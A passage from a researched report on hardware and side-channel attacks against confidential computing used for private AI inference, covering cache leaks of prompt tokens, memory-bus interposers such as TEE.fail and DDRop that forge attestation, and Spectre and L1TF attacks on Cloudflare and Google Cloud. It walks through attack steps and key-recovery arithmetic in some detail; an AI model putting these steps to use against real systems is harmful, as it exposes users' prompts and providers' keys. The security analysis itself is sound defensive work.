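Gao and colleagues tested the attack on ten inference programs. It worked on all ten when the model ran on the CPU and on nine when it ran on a GPU. The exception was Hugging Face's Transformers, which reads the embedding table on the GPU, where an attacker monitoring the CPU cache cannot observe it. Giving each program its own copy of the model prevents sharing through the model file. In llama.cpp, this made loading 17% slower and used about 32% more memory with two or more copies running.

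Adiletta and Sunar (2025), in *Spill The Beans*, used the same technique, but their program checked only a selected list of tokens, one after another. A longer list covers more of the vocabulary but increases the time between checks of each token, so the evidence may leave the cache before the next check. A list of about 200 tokens worked best in their initial tests.

Their main target was an API key that the model repeated while writing code. An API key is a password-like string that lets one program use another's services. The keys were random hexadecimal characters, which break into a limited set of tokens, so a short list covered most of those tokens. A single exchange revealed 80% to 90% of a key on average. Recovering the whole key took 18 exchanges with a list of 200 tokens, or nine with a list of 400. The model might repeat a key that often in a long programming session, but would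 not in a single request.

One exchange in ordinary English revealed up to 40% of the tokens. The revealed tokens were among the most common, such as "the" and "and", which carry little of a text's meaning. The result shows that the leak exists, but not that an attacker could read the conversation.

The two teams disagree about why a CPU attack works when the model runs on a GPU. Adiletta and Sunar suspect that NVIDIA's unified memory keeps matching copies of the embedding table on both devices. Gao and colleagues say that common local inference programs read the table on the CPU by default. Gao's explanation is more convincing because the attack failed on the one program that read the table on the GPU, and both teams used llama.cpp.

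| | TDXRay | *I Know What You Said* | *Spill The Beans* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Operator or intruder with control of the hypervisor | Ordinary program | Ordinary program |
| Leaking step | Vocabulary lookup | Embedding lookup | Embedding lookup |
| Main condition | Known vocabulary and about six hours to locate it | Shared copy of the model file | Shared copy of the model file, and a core that shares part of its cache with the victim's |
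| Best evidence | 57% to 63% of short questions recovered exactly | 94.8% character similarity for output | 80% to 90% of an API key in one exchange |

The local attacks need shared memory, which limits the risk from co-tenants. Two customers in separate virtual machines share a copy of a model only if both have loaded the same data and the host merges identical pages to save memory. An operator can turn that merging off. These attacks are more relevant to personal computers, and to company servers where several people's programs can read the same model file.

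### What side channels reveal about the model

Experiments that target the model itself differ in what they recover. An attacker may learn the architecture (the number, type and size of the layers) or the sparsity (which weights are zero). Neither is enough to run the model, which requires the weights or a substitute set that behaves in much the same way.

*NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) reports two side channels in the NVLink connections between GPUs. Transfers slow down when another program uses the same link, and the GPU's performance counters include other programs' traffic in their totals. An attacker can use either to learn how much data moves and when, but not the data itself.

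With these signals, an attacker on the same machine could tell which of 18 applications, including deep-learning models, was running, with a best F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 97.8%. In another test, the attacker identified which of 50 characters someone was rendering in the 3D program Blender, with an F1 score of 91.6%. This second test also worked on Google Cloud between virtual machines (VMs) with separate GPUs, with a score above 88%. The attacker there installed an older driver in their own VM to regain access to the counters.

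In this last result, the attacker identified a character from a known set and recovered no prompts or weights. Kaiser's slides describe it as reading across virtual machines "at 88% rate", which wrongly suggests that the attacker copied data. Zhang and colleagues tested two old GPU generations, the P100 and V100, and left newer versions of NVLink to future work. Encrypting NVLink traffic, as Blackwell GPUs can, would not by itself hide how much data crosses the link.

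*THOR* (Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) describes a leak in Intel's Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), a unit in recent server processors that speeds up the arithmetic of neural networks. The unit works faster when its inputs contain zeros. A thousand multiplications took an average of 54,005 cycles with no zeros, 45,953 when half the values were zero and 38,747 when all were zero.

The attacker sends inputs to the model and times the response. A non-zero input makes the calculation slower only if the matching weight is also non-zero. The attacker tries many random patterns of zero and non-zero inputs, each paired with its exact opposite, and records which took longer. Positions with non-zero weights gradually stand out, because their inputs are non-zero more often in the slower pattern.

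In a single-layer network, this identified which of 64 weights were zero, with 60% accuracy after five minutes and 100% after fifty, but it did not reveal the values of the other weights. At the same rate, mapping the zeros in a model with a billion weights would take about 1,500 years. An attacker would also struggle to choose the inputs to a large model's deeper layers, since those come from earlier layers. Dizani and colleagues suggest that knowing which weights are zero could help an attacker design misleading inputs or learn about the training data, but they did not demonstrate either.

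The leak itself is credible, since Intel confirmed the findings and the timing difference remained when the researchers fixed the processor's speed. The researchers say that a TEE such as SGX would not remove it. They propose keeping the matrix unit active at all times, because the difference was hard to measure when the unit had not been idle. Keeping it active raised power use by 2.6% to 12.3%.

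An older experiment, *HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), went further and attacked neural networks on AMD's SEV through the ciphertext in memory. SEV's memory encryption is deterministic, so a host that can read the ciphertext can detect when a value repeats at the same address. *HyperTheft* used a hypernetwork, a neural network that produces weights for another network, to turn such patterns into a working substitute for the victim's model.

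The substitutes reached 77% to 97% accuracy on test data, even though the attacker did not know the victim's architecture or have valid inputs for it. They were good enough to use and to help prepare further attacks, though they were not copies of the original weights. Intel TDX blocks the software route by returning a fixed pattern when the host reads protected memory, but this does not stop an attacker from capturing ciphertext from the memory bus.

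*Activation Functions Considered Harmful* describes the attack closest to literal theft, in which a malicious host can recover a network's actual weights and biases (the constants added to its weighted sums) from partial traces of memory accesses inside Intel SGX. The paper reports better results than an established method of copying models from their answers, which needs around 100 queries per parameter for simple classification networks.

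That result makes side channels a serious risk for small proprietary models that run in a CPU enclave. It does not carry over easily to large language models, whose weights mostly sit in GPU memory. If the number of queries still grew with the number of weights, attacking even a small language model would take a billion queries at one query per weight, and an operator could limit or notice that many.

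## Experiments with physical access to the hardware

Intel and AMD processors can stop a hostile host from reading a confidential VM's ciphertext through software, but someone who opens the server can collect it from the memory bus. Since autumn 2025, researchers have published four experiments in which an interposer let them steal keys, forge attestation or tamper with protected memory. These attacks work without breaking the encryption algorithm because chipmakers gave up two guarantees when they extended memory encryption to whole servers.

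### What server chips gave up

The original Intel SGX, designed for PCs, protected a small region of memory and checked it thoroughly. For each 64-byte cache line, the processor stored a tag (a checksum made with a secret key) to detect altered data. It also stored a version number, which rose with every write, to detect old data put back in place of new. The encryption used the version number too, so writing the same value twice gave different ciphertexts.

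The version numbers needed protection too, or an attacker could have restored an old number along with the old data. The numbers took up too much space to keep inside the processor, so SGX arranged them in a tree. Each number higher up covered a group below it, and only the top of the tree stayed on the chip. To check one cache line, the processor had to check the whole branch above it.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) say in the conference poster *TEE.fail* that Intel changed the design to raise protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. A rough calculation shows why the tree was hard to keep at that size. With an 8-byte version number for each cache line, 512 MB of data needs 64 MB of version numbers, while 1 TB needs 128 GB. If each number in the tree covers eight below it, the tree has about eight levels for 512 MB and about twelve for 1 TB. Most of the larger tree would be in main memory,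 so a single read of data could require several more reads to check it.

Intel's server chips instead use AES-XTS, which turns each 16-byte block of data P into ciphertext C:

C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

E is encryption with a secret key, T is a mask that the processor calculates from the block's address, and ⊕ is XOR, which flips a bit in one value wherever the other value has a 1. The key and the mask for a given address stay the same from one write to the next, so the encryption is deterministic, like AMD's, and the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. The mask only prevents an observer from comparing data at different addresses. Neither company's server design provides freshness.

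This is a reasonable compromise against software attackers, because the processor also restricts which programs can read or replace the ciphertext. Those restrictions do not affect a circuit attached to the memory bus.

### Recognising repeated values

Suppose a program processes a secret number one digit at a time, and each digit is between 0 and 3. For each digit, the program picks an entry from a four-entry table and copies it to the same working address. The ciphertexts in this example are shortened to two characters.

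| Step | Secret digit | Ciphertext on the bus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | A9 |
| 2 | 0 | 14 |
| 3 | 2 | A9 |
| 4 | 3 | 7C |

An observer who sees only the last column can tell that the first and third digits are equal. To identify the digits, the observer needs a dictionary that maps ciphertexts to digits. If the program has already processed the known digits 0, 1, 2, 3 at the same address, the observer will have recorded the ciphertexts 14, E0, A9, 7C. The observer can then look up the new ciphertexts to get 2, 0, 2, 3 without decrypting anything.

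This works for values from a short list but not for a random value that appears only once, because the observer has nothing to compare it with.

Digital signatures are a good target because their calculations involve short lists of values. In ECDSA, a common signature scheme, the signer picks a new secret number k for each signature and publishes two numbers, r and s. If z is derived from the message, d is the private key and n is a public constant, then:

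s = k⁻¹(z + r·d) mod n

Anyone who learns k can rearrange this to find the private key:

d = (s·k − z)·r⁻¹ mod n

The signer never reuses k, but an attacker who recovers one k can forge every later signature. Many programs process k in small groups of bits, using a table as in the example.

Constant-time code does not prevent this. It reads every table entry so that the pattern of reads is the same for each digit, but it still stores the selected entry in memory. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from the constant-time ECDSA code in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, while it ran inside a confidential VM on an AMD Zen 5 processor. The processor had ciphertext hiding, a feature AMD added to stop the hypervisor from reading a VM's ciphertext, but the researchers read the ciphertext from the bus.

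### Making the processor accept old data

Without freshness protection, an attacker who can interfere with writes can make the processor accept old data. Suppose a memory location holds the setting "debug on", which encrypts to 5B. The processor then writes "debug off", which encrypts to E1, but an interposer discards the write. The next time the processor reads the location, it gets 5B, which decrypts correctly to "debug on".

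Adding a tag to each piece of data wouldn't fix this, because the old tag is still beside the old data and the two still match. The processor would need a protected version number to detect that it had received the first version instead of the second.

An interposer that drops writes could also prevent a server from erasing buffers. If the server overwrites a prompt with zeros and the interposer discards those writes, the prompt stays in memory. It is still encrypted, so the attacker would need another way to read it.

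### WireTap and Battering RAM

The first two attacks targeted DDR4, the older generation of server memory. WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, uses a passive interposer, which records traffic without changing it. The researchers slowed the memory bus so that second-hand electronics could keep up, then used a dictionary of ciphertexts to extract a machine's SGX attestation key. According to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*, this took less than 45 minutes.

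Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses an active interposer, which changes where data goes. It followed BadRAM, an attack that made two addresses refer to the same physical memory, using equipment that SecurityWeek priced at $10. Vendors responded to BadRAM with firmware checks, but according to TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), the abstract of a talk on both attacks, Battering RAM defeats them by creating the duplicate addresses while the machine is running. A start-up check detects nothing because the interposer has not yet interfered.

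The duplicate addresses let an attacker copy ciphertext out of protected memory and put it back later. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, describes how the researchers used this on Intel and AMD chips. On Intel, they copied a victim enclave's ciphertext into their own enclave, where the processor decrypted it. This works because server SGX uses the same memory key for every enclave on the machine. On AMD, they saved the encrypted launch hash of a genuine VM and restored it while starting an altered one. Fabricked later made the same substitution through firmware.

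Keysight adds that these two attacks do not directly apply to DDR5 memory or to TDX. Less than a week later, however, passive attacks were shown to work against both.

### From ciphertext to a false GPU attestation

TEE.fail, published in October 2025, extended passive interposer attacks to DDR5 memory. Earlier work had estimated that such a setup would cost around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 with tweezers, simple soldering irons and an outdated, second-hand logic analyser (an instrument that records digital signals).

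They wanted a Provisioning Certification Key, which belongs to one Intel processor and certifies the keys that sign its attestation reports. An enclave signed by Intel holds it, and both SGX and TDX rely on it. The attack ran as follows:

1. Intel requires at least eight memory modules, with 16 channels between them, before it allows SGX or TDX to run. The interposer could observe only one channel. The researchers worked out how the processor distributes addresses and modified the operating system's kernel to put the data they wanted on that channel.
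2. They flushed the processor's cache to force data out to memory, and controlled the enclave's execution so that the analyser recorded at the right moments.
3. While the enclave produced a signature, they matched the ciphertexts on the bus against a dictionary and calculated the certification key. A single signing operation was enough.
4. They used the stolen key to certify a new signing key that had never been inside an enclave. With it, they could sign any SGX or TDX report they liked.
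5. They took a genuine attestation from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer and presented it with their forged TDX report, as if the GPU were their own.

The GPU workload then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection. GPU attestation depends on the confidential VM's report, which the researchers had forged, so they did not have to steal a key from the GPU or read its memory.

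The processor attacked in TEE.fail had Intel's "UpToDate" status, so a customer checking for missing security updates would have found none. Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and its Xeon 6 as affected. Schneier quotes a description of TEE.fail as a three-minute attack that also requires a compromised kernel. The three minutes presumably exclude preparing the server.

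The result puts both users' prompts and developers' model weights at risk. A user's software could check the attestation, find it valid and send a prompt to a machine whose operator reads everything. A developer could lose the weights if a key service releases the model's decryption key to any machine with an acceptable report. The researchers did not steal a model this way, but a service that checked only the attestation would have no way to refuse them. The attacker would get the whole model in one download, so this is a far more realistic way to steal weights than the slow CPU leaks.

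### Why one key matters beyond one machine

A thief can use a stolen certification key on any computer, and Keysight points out that someone verifying a report cannot tell that it came from a compromised key. An attacker could therefore buy a server, extract its key in a workshop, and impersonate a protected machine elsewhere. Intel can revoke a key once it learns of the theft.

Customers' data is therefore at risk from poorly guarded servers they have never used. The attacker still has to get the customer's requests to the false machine, which is easy on a network where anyone can contribute a server and much harder if a company sends requests only to machines in its own guarded buildings.

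Chuang and colleagues tested the consequences on software and networks already in use:

- BuilderNet uses TDX to assemble blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain and handles millions of dollars in value each month. A malicious operator could extract its configuration secrets and trade ahead of other people's transactions without detection.
- dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network, runs applications inside TDX. The researchers broke the protection of two applications built on it, a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation without running in a TEE.
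- Secret, a blockchain network for private contracts, gives every participating server the same master key, stored in an enclave. The researchers extracted one server's private key from its enclave and used it to obtain the master key.

The dstack case is the closest to an AI inference service, since a user of that language-model front end would have received a valid attestation even though their data was not private. The attack on Secret shows that better protection for Intel's attestation keys would not be enough, because the researchers took an application's key directly from memory without attacking Intel's keys. An inference service that gave all its servers the same private key would have a similar weakness, because tapping one server would expose the traffic of the others.

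These demonstrations establish what a dishonest operator could do, and are not evidence that one had done it.

### DDRop

Passive interposers on DDR5 needed bulky equipment and slowed the memory bus, which an operator might notice. Active attacks seemed limited to DDR4, because DDR5 sends commands in a different format that makes Battering RAM's address manipulation impractical.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by discarding writes. An interposer causes an error in a command on its way to the memory module, then blocks the signal the module uses to report it. The module ignores the command, and the processor continues as if the write had succeeded. The interposer runs at full DDR5 speed and takes minutes to install. Its parts cost $159 in a batch of ten, excluding labour and development. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP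 Confidential Computing* (2026) reports the researchers' claim that DDRop is the first active interposer attack to work on DDR5.

On Intel TDX, the attack targets the page tables that assign physical memory to each confidential VM. A trusted Intel module maintains these tables and encrypts them with the VM's key. When the host adds a page to a table, the module first fills it with empty entries. The attacker starts their own confidential VM, leaves false entries in the memory that will become its next table page, and discards the module's writes, so the false entries remain and decrypt correctly. The attacker's VM can then map any physical address on the machine, including memory that belongs to other VMs. De Meulemeester and colleagues say this step works every time.

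The attacker's next options depend on TDX's integrity mode. The default mode, logical integrity, stores no cryptographic tag with the data, unlike the optional cryptographic integrity mode.

In the default mode, the researchers read the memory of another customer's VM by turning on its debug mode, as in Fabricked. The attacker's VM overwrites the victim's encrypted settings, and each attempt again has a 50% chance of success. The attacker then restores the original ciphertext, and the victim keeps running with its attestation status unchanged.

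Cryptographic integrity prevents this tampering between VMs with different keys, but it does not stop an attacker from forging the attestation of their own VM. The attacker starts a VM with a backdoor and maps the memory that holds its launch measurement, the hash of its initial code. Because this memory uses the attacker's own key, they can replace the hash with that of a trusted program. Intel's module then puts the false hash in a valid report. After the DDR4 attacks, Intel had pointed to cryptographic integrity as a help against duplicate addresses, but DDRop shows that a new customer can still be tricked into trusting a backdoored VM.

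DDRop's results are weaker on AMD SEV-SNP. De Meulemeester and colleagues report that the attack can interfere with protected VMs there, but they claim forged attestation only for Intel TDX. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, which summarises The Hacker News, calls the effect on SEV-SNP "more limited". SEV-SNP still lacks freshness, so AMD's better result probably reflects how its chips store page ownership and settings, not stronger encryption. The result is a poor reason to choose AMD for protection against physical attacks, since TEE.fail extracted keys from a current AMD processor.

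| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail | DDRop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Autumn 2025 | September 2025 | October 2025 | September 2026 |
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 | DDR5 |
| Interposer | Passive | Active | Passive | Active |
| Cost | About $1,000 | $50 | Under $1,000 | $159 in parts |
| Access | Recording equipment on the bus; control of the enclave | Brief access to the motherboard; control of the host | Recording equipment on the bus; control of the kernel | One brief visit; control of the hypervisor and BIOS |
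| Result on Intel | SGX attestation key | Reading and writing SGX memory | Attestation key for SGX and TDX | Reading TDX VMs in default mode; forged TDX attestation |
| Result on AMD | None reported | Forged SEV-SNP attestation | Application keys from SEV-SNP | Interference with SEV-SNP VMs |

DDRop forges a report on the machine that has the interposer, whereas TEE.fail produces a key that works anywhere. TEE.fail is therefore more useful to a criminal who has one server to experiment on. DDRop is more dangerous when used by an insider at a data centre, because it is small and fast, and runs entirely in software after the one visit.

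### Memory inside the chip package

All four experiments require a removable memory module. Apple's M-series processors and NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs do not use removable modules for their main memory. Apple mounts the memory chips on the processor's package, and NVIDIA puts stacks of high-bandwidth memory next to the GPU inside its package. An attacker would have to remove chips or cut into the package, then reconnect everything well enough for the machine to run.

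High-bandwidth memory would be especially difficult to attack this way. An HBM3 stack has 1,024 data connections, compared with 64 on an ordinary memory module, and they are much smaller and closer together, so a $159 board of switches would not fit between them.

An attacker who did reach those connections could find the rest of the attack easier. Hopper and Blackwell GPUs keep weights in high-bandwidth memory as plaintext, so the attacker would need neither a dictionary nor a stolen key. The protection comes almost entirely from the difficulty of reaching the connections. None of the four experiments tested that difficulty, and a failed attempt on a server module is little evidence of what a well-equipped laboratory could do to a GPU it was willing to destroy.

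The owner of a Mac that processes strangers' prompts has unlimited time with it and can practise on other machines of the same model. This makes a physical attack more plausible than in a guarded data centre, but it remains unproven. The owner would probably find a kernel exploit cheaper and easier to repeat.

In-package memory also protects only the component that has it. TEE.fail defeated the attestation of a GPU with well-protected memory by attacking a CPU that used ordinary memory modules. To extend this protection to the whole inference system, an operator would need in-package memory on both the CPU and the GPU, including wherever the server decrypts and tokenizes prompts.

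### Power and electromagnetic measurement

An attacker with physical access can also measure the chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions, which vary slightly with the values it processes. To recover a weight, the attacker records these signals while the chip multiplies the weight by many known inputs. They then predict how the signals would vary for each possible value of the weight. The value whose predictions best match the recordings is probably the right one.

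Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2025) used this method in *BarraCUDA* to recover weights and biases from neural networks on NVIDIA Jetson boards, small computers for devices such as robots and cameras. Encrypting the memory would not have stopped them, because the signals come from the arithmetic. The experiment should concern companies that ship proprietary models inside products they sell. It is weak evidence that the attack would work on large language models in data centres, where a GPU performs far more calculations at once, often for several users, and the attacker would have billions of weights to recover.

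### Who can reach the server

According to SC Media, Intel and AMD acknowledged the DDRop findings but placed them outside their threat models, as they had with the earlier attacks. A simple software patch is not feasible. Intel had already told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption on current processors, so current servers will probably remain vulnerable until their owners replace them.

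The companies assume that whoever runs the data centre keeps attackers away from the machines. Intel advises those who rely on a platform to know how it is physically protected, but attestation does not provide this information. Daniel Genkin, who worked on both WireTap and TEE.fail, says in Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) that "we don't know where the hardware is."

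According to the same article, large cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google have very strong protection against physical and supply-chain attacks, which makes TEE.fail much harder to carry out there. The article leaves open whether a government could legally compel a provider to attack its own machines. KU Leuven (2025) lists maintenance staff and large-scale state surveillance as ways for an attacker to reach a motherboard, and says Battering RAM leaves no trace. De Meulemeester and colleagues add that someone could plant an interposer in a server on its way to the guarded building.

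The chipmakers' reply is therefore adequate for a customer who trusts the provider's buildings and staff and mainly wants protection from other tenants and remote intruders. It is of little use if the operator is a stranger running a server at home, because equipment that costs less than the server's memory may be enough to make all the server's attestations meaningless.

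## Evidence from services in operation

Most of the experiments described so far ran on the researchers' own machines, where they chose the hardware and software and kept other activity low. A commercial server is busy, its operator patches it, and an outsider doesn't know exactly what it runs. VUSec says that after eight years of research, security specialists still doubted whether speculative attacks were a serious threat in practice. Two teams have since tested this on commercial services, one on Cloudflare's and the other on Google's and Amazon's. Each team stole a credential of a kind that AI inference services also use, though neither attacked such a service.

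### A token stolen between Cloudflare Workers

Cloudflare Workers runs customers' JavaScript programs, called Workers, in data centres close to their users. To start them quickly, it puts thousands of customers' Workers in the same operating-system process. Each Worker has its own isolate, a compartment that the JavaScript engine V8 keeps separate from the others. Flushing the branch predictor between processes doesn't protect these Workers from each other, because the processor stays in the same process when it switches between them.

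Cloudflare knew about this risk and removed the timing tools that a Spectre attacker would normally use. A Worker's clock stops while its code runs, and the code cannot start a second thread to count time. Cloudflare was still able to attack its own platform with Spectre, leaking 120 bits an hour in what it called an ideal scenario. In response, it added a detector that moves suspicious Workers into separate processes.

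*Remote-Timer-as-a-Service*, by Cloudflare employees and researchers at the University of Edinburgh, describes an attack on the live service while the detector was running. The attack leaked up to 12 bits a second, 360 times the earlier rate. The team attacked only Workers that it owned. It did the research in 2024 and early 2025 and published it in August 2026.

An attacker could easily get a Worker into the same process as the victim's. Any Cloudflare server can run any Worker, and each server ran all its Workers in one process. Schwarzl and Pedersen, in *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers*, explain that when the attacker's Worker requests the victim's web address, Cloudflare usually starts the victim's Worker in the same process. Repeated requests keep it there.

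The attacker's Worker measured time by exchanging messages with a program that had a working clock. The best timer ran on the same machine, in a container that Cloudflare offers to paying customers. A server about 1,200 km away in Stockholm also gave readings accurate to a fraction of a millisecond on average, though individual readings varied more.

The processor reads cached data only a few nanoseconds faster than uncached data, a difference far too small for such a timer to measure. The team therefore used a pattern of memory accesses that turns one cached item into a long series of slow reads. These add up to a difference of only about 0.4 milliseconds before interruptions from other work destroy the pattern. The attacker then sets it up again and repeats the measurement until the total difference is larger than the timer's error. A noisier machine requires more repetitions, which slows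 the attack but doesn't stop it.

The researchers planted a login token in the victim Worker and read it one bit at a time. At 12 bits a second, copying a 200-byte token would take a little over two minutes once the attacker had found it. The researchers measured 99.16% accuracy in a related test and report similar results for the token. At that accuracy, the copy would contain about 13 wrong bits, so an attacker would probably have to read the token more than once.

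The top speed came from favourable conditions. The researchers kept both Workers on one machine and ran the tests at night, when its processor was 10% to 25% busy. Cloudflare also gave them internal tools to check their results and supply a memory address for one test. Over about three days of trials, the preparation stage failed more often when the machine was busier. However, the timing difference persisted through 253 sessions over 28 hours, and an attacker can choose a quiet time. Schwarzl and Pedersen suggest using an Australian data centre during European business hours. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the attack works in production than that it would usually reach 12 bits a second.

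### Why Cloudflare's detector missed it

The detector isolated a Worker only after its run had finished. Cloudflare normally limited a run to 30 seconds of processor time, but it also offers long-lived Workers called Durable Objects, for uses such as chat. Each incoming message reset their time limit. The researchers sent regular messages to keep a single run going for anywhere from five to more than 20 hours, which was long enough to steal the token before the detector isolated the Worker.

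The detector also looked for an unusually high ratio of wrong branch predictions to instruction-address lookups. The messages to the timer caused many extra lookups, which lowered the ratio and made the attack look like an ordinary program with a lot of network traffic.

Cloudflare can fix the delay by checking Workers while they run, and Schwarzl and Pedersen say the company has improved how the detector handles long runs and heavy traffic. The ratio is harder to fix because attackers control how much traffic their own programs generate. *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* concludes that any detector relying on this kind of ratio has the same weakness.

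Cloudflare also made two changes that don't depend on recognising an attacker. It adopted V8's sandbox, which replaces many full memory addresses with offsets inside a limited region. The published attack no longer works because it needed a full address. In September 2025 the company began using memory protection keys, a processor feature that blocks access to memory labelled with a different key. With about 12 keys for thousands of customers, random assignment would block about 92% of accesses between isolates. Cloudflare therefore rotates the keys so that neighbouring sandboxes never share one. Schwarzl and Pedersen say that neither change is a complete defence against Spectre.

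### L1TF Reloaded on Google Cloud and AWS

Cloudflare's customers shared a process, so the boundary between them was unusually weak. Large cloud providers normally give each customer a separate virtual machine. In *Rain*, Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues tested whether a customer with this stronger separation could still steal another's data by combining two weaknesses that the industry had considered under control since 2018.

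L1TF, or L1 Terminal Fault, is a flaw in older Intel processors. When a program uses a page-table entry marked invalid, the processor should refuse access. An affected processor first checks the L1 cache, the small cache inside each core, for data at that entry's physical address. If the data is there, the processor uses it speculatively before reporting the error. Customers control the page tables inside their own virtual machines, so a malicious customer can put any of the host's physical addresses in the entry.

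Cloud providers responded by clearing the L1 cache at certain switches from the hypervisor to a virtual machine, and by not running two customers' virtual machines on one core at once. An attacker could then read only data the hypervisor itself had loaded on that core, which is rarely worth stealing.

Hertogh and colleagues used a half-Spectre gadget to make the hypervisor load a victim's data into the L1 cache. A half-Spectre gadget is code that can speculatively load data from an address the attacker chooses but does nothing afterwards to reveal it. Such code is common, and developers often leave it in place because it is harmless alone. One of the attacker's threads called the hypervisor repeatedly to trigger the load, and a second thread on the same core used L1TF to read the data. The rule that keeps different customers off the same core helped the attacker by ensuring that both threads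 ran on one core.

In 2020, Google had tried to remove these gadgets from KVM, the Linux hypervisor, but the researchers found a usable one after a few hours of reading the code.

### How realistic the cloud test was

Google and Amazon gave permission for the attacks and knew in advance which machines the team would attack and when. The researchers used ordinary customer accounts and had no inside information about the software. They rented whole production servers, so no other customer's data was at risk. Both companies confirmed that their shared servers use the same hardware and software as the rented ones, and differ only in which virtual machines the companies place on the same server.

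The team arranged for the attacker and victim to be on the same server, so the experiment doesn't show how an attacker would get onto a particular customer's server. Doing so would be a serious obstacle for someone who wanted one company's data, but it matters less to a thief who would take anyone's, because the attack also reveals which other virtual machines are on the server.

The attack on Google Cloud targeted the private key of an Nginx web server. It recovered the whole key in 25 of 28 runs, and the successful runs took 14.2 hours on average.

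| Stage | Average time |
|---|---|
| Find the physical address of the data that the gadget uses | 10.9 hours |
| Find the victim's virtual machine | 2.6 hours |
| Find the web server inside it | 0.3 hours |
| Copy the key | 0.4 hours |

The search for the gadget's data took between half an hour and three days. The attacker then followed addresses in the host's records to the victim's virtual machine, and addresses in the victim's own records to the web server.

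The attack read about one byte a second, and on Google Cloud about half the bytes were wrong because of a defence that Google has not made public. The researchers compensated by checking each part of the trail of records. For instance, if one record pointed to another, they checked that the second pointed back. They could also check the key itself, which consists of two large prime numbers, because a reading error almost always produces a number that isn't prime.

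Noise made little difference to the attack. The team added virtual machines that kept the server's cache, disks and network busy, and sent the victim's web server 100 requests a second. The attack still succeeded in all ten runs, taking 15.2 hours on average. Other customers' programs run on other cores, each with its own L1 cache, which probably explains why they disturbed this attack less than the one on Cloudflare.

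### What Amazon blocked and Google changed

The same attack on AWS revealed data about the host, including the presence of the victims' virtual machines, but none of the data inside them. Amazon removes customers' memory from the hypervisor's address space, so an attacker cannot make the hypervisor load it. In *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded*, Saidi says that the attack does not put customers' data on Amazon's Nitro hypervisor at risk.

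The experiment largely supports Saidi's claim. Hertogh and colleagues confirmed that customers' memory and saved register values were missing from the places where they would normally have read them, but they did not check every other place such data might appear, such as the hypervisor's input and output buffers. VUSec's disclosure report concludes that the attack directly endangered customers' data on Google but not on AWS, where it weakened the system. Information about the host could still help an attacker who has another exploit, for example by revealing where the kernel is in memory.

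The researchers reported the attack in May 2025 and made it public that August. Google and Amazon both installed a patch that removes the gadget from KVM. On its affected machines, Google also added address space isolation, which normally keeps sensitive data out of the hypervisor's reach. It paid the researchers over $150,000, the largest reward its cloud programme had ever given. CyberScoop reports that Amazon sponsored part of the work, which is a reason for some caution about the researchers' praise for the two companies. It is not a reason to doubt the theft of the key, since Google and Amazon both reproduced the exploit on their own clouds.

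Neither company can repair the flaw in the old processors. Cloud providers don't publish how many of these processors they still use, so Hertogh and colleagues counted the types of general-purpose virtual machine that could run on them. They found four of Amazon's ten Intel-based types and four of Google's 20. Another half-Spectre gadget might therefore make the attack possible again wherever a provider relies only on removing gadgets.

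### What carries over to an inference service

Both experiments weaken the argument that production machines are too noisy for speculative attacks to succeed. They are weaker evidence about the prompt-stealing attacks, because an observer of a busy tokenizer has to separate several users' text inside the same server, which is a different problem from noise made by other programs. Neither experiment bears on physical attacks.

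The Cloudflare attack requires the attacker's code to run in the victim's process. The AI systems closest to this setup are platforms that run different customers' tools, or scripts written by a model, in isolates within one process. *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* also describes chatbots as a typical use of services like Workers. A chatbot's Worker may hold the API key for its model, and an attacker who stole the key could use the model at the owner's expense without attacking the inference server.

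L1TF Reloaded is more relevant to an inference server in an ordinary virtual machine on an old Intel processor. Such a server may hold the same kind of private key as the Nginx server, and an attacker with that key who could also intercept traffic could impersonate the service to its users. The leak is too slow and inaccurate to capture much of the prompts, which stay in memory only briefly, and it cannot read weights in a GPU's memory. L1TF Reloaded is also not evidence against Intel TDX, because L1TF does not affect the newer processors that have TDX.

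### Diverted attested connections

A weakness in attestation affects private AI services more directly. An attestation report shows that a genuine protected machine is running approved software, but a client also needs proof that its connection ends inside that machine. Attested TLS is supposed to guarantee this by tying the report to TLS, the protocol that encrypts ordinary web connections.

Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker can separate the attestation report from the connection, so that the client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data for a malicious one. The team tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026).

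For example, suppose servers A and B run the same approved software and share a private key, and the signed report contains the matching public key. An attacker breaks into B and copies the private key. When a client tries to connect to A, the attacker redirects the connection to their own computer and forwards A's genuine report. The report lists the approved software and has a valid signature and the expected public key, so the client sends its prompt. The attacker can then decrypt the prompt with the key copied from B.

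In this example, B exposes the client even if A has perfect physical security and every available patch. Requiring a recent firmware version doesn't help, because the report correctly gives A's version. Revoking stolen attestation keys, Intel's remedy after an attack like TEE.fail, doesn't help either, because the report is authentic.

The attacker also has to redirect the client's traffic. A remote criminal may find that difficult, but a dishonest operator or cloud provider already controls the routing.

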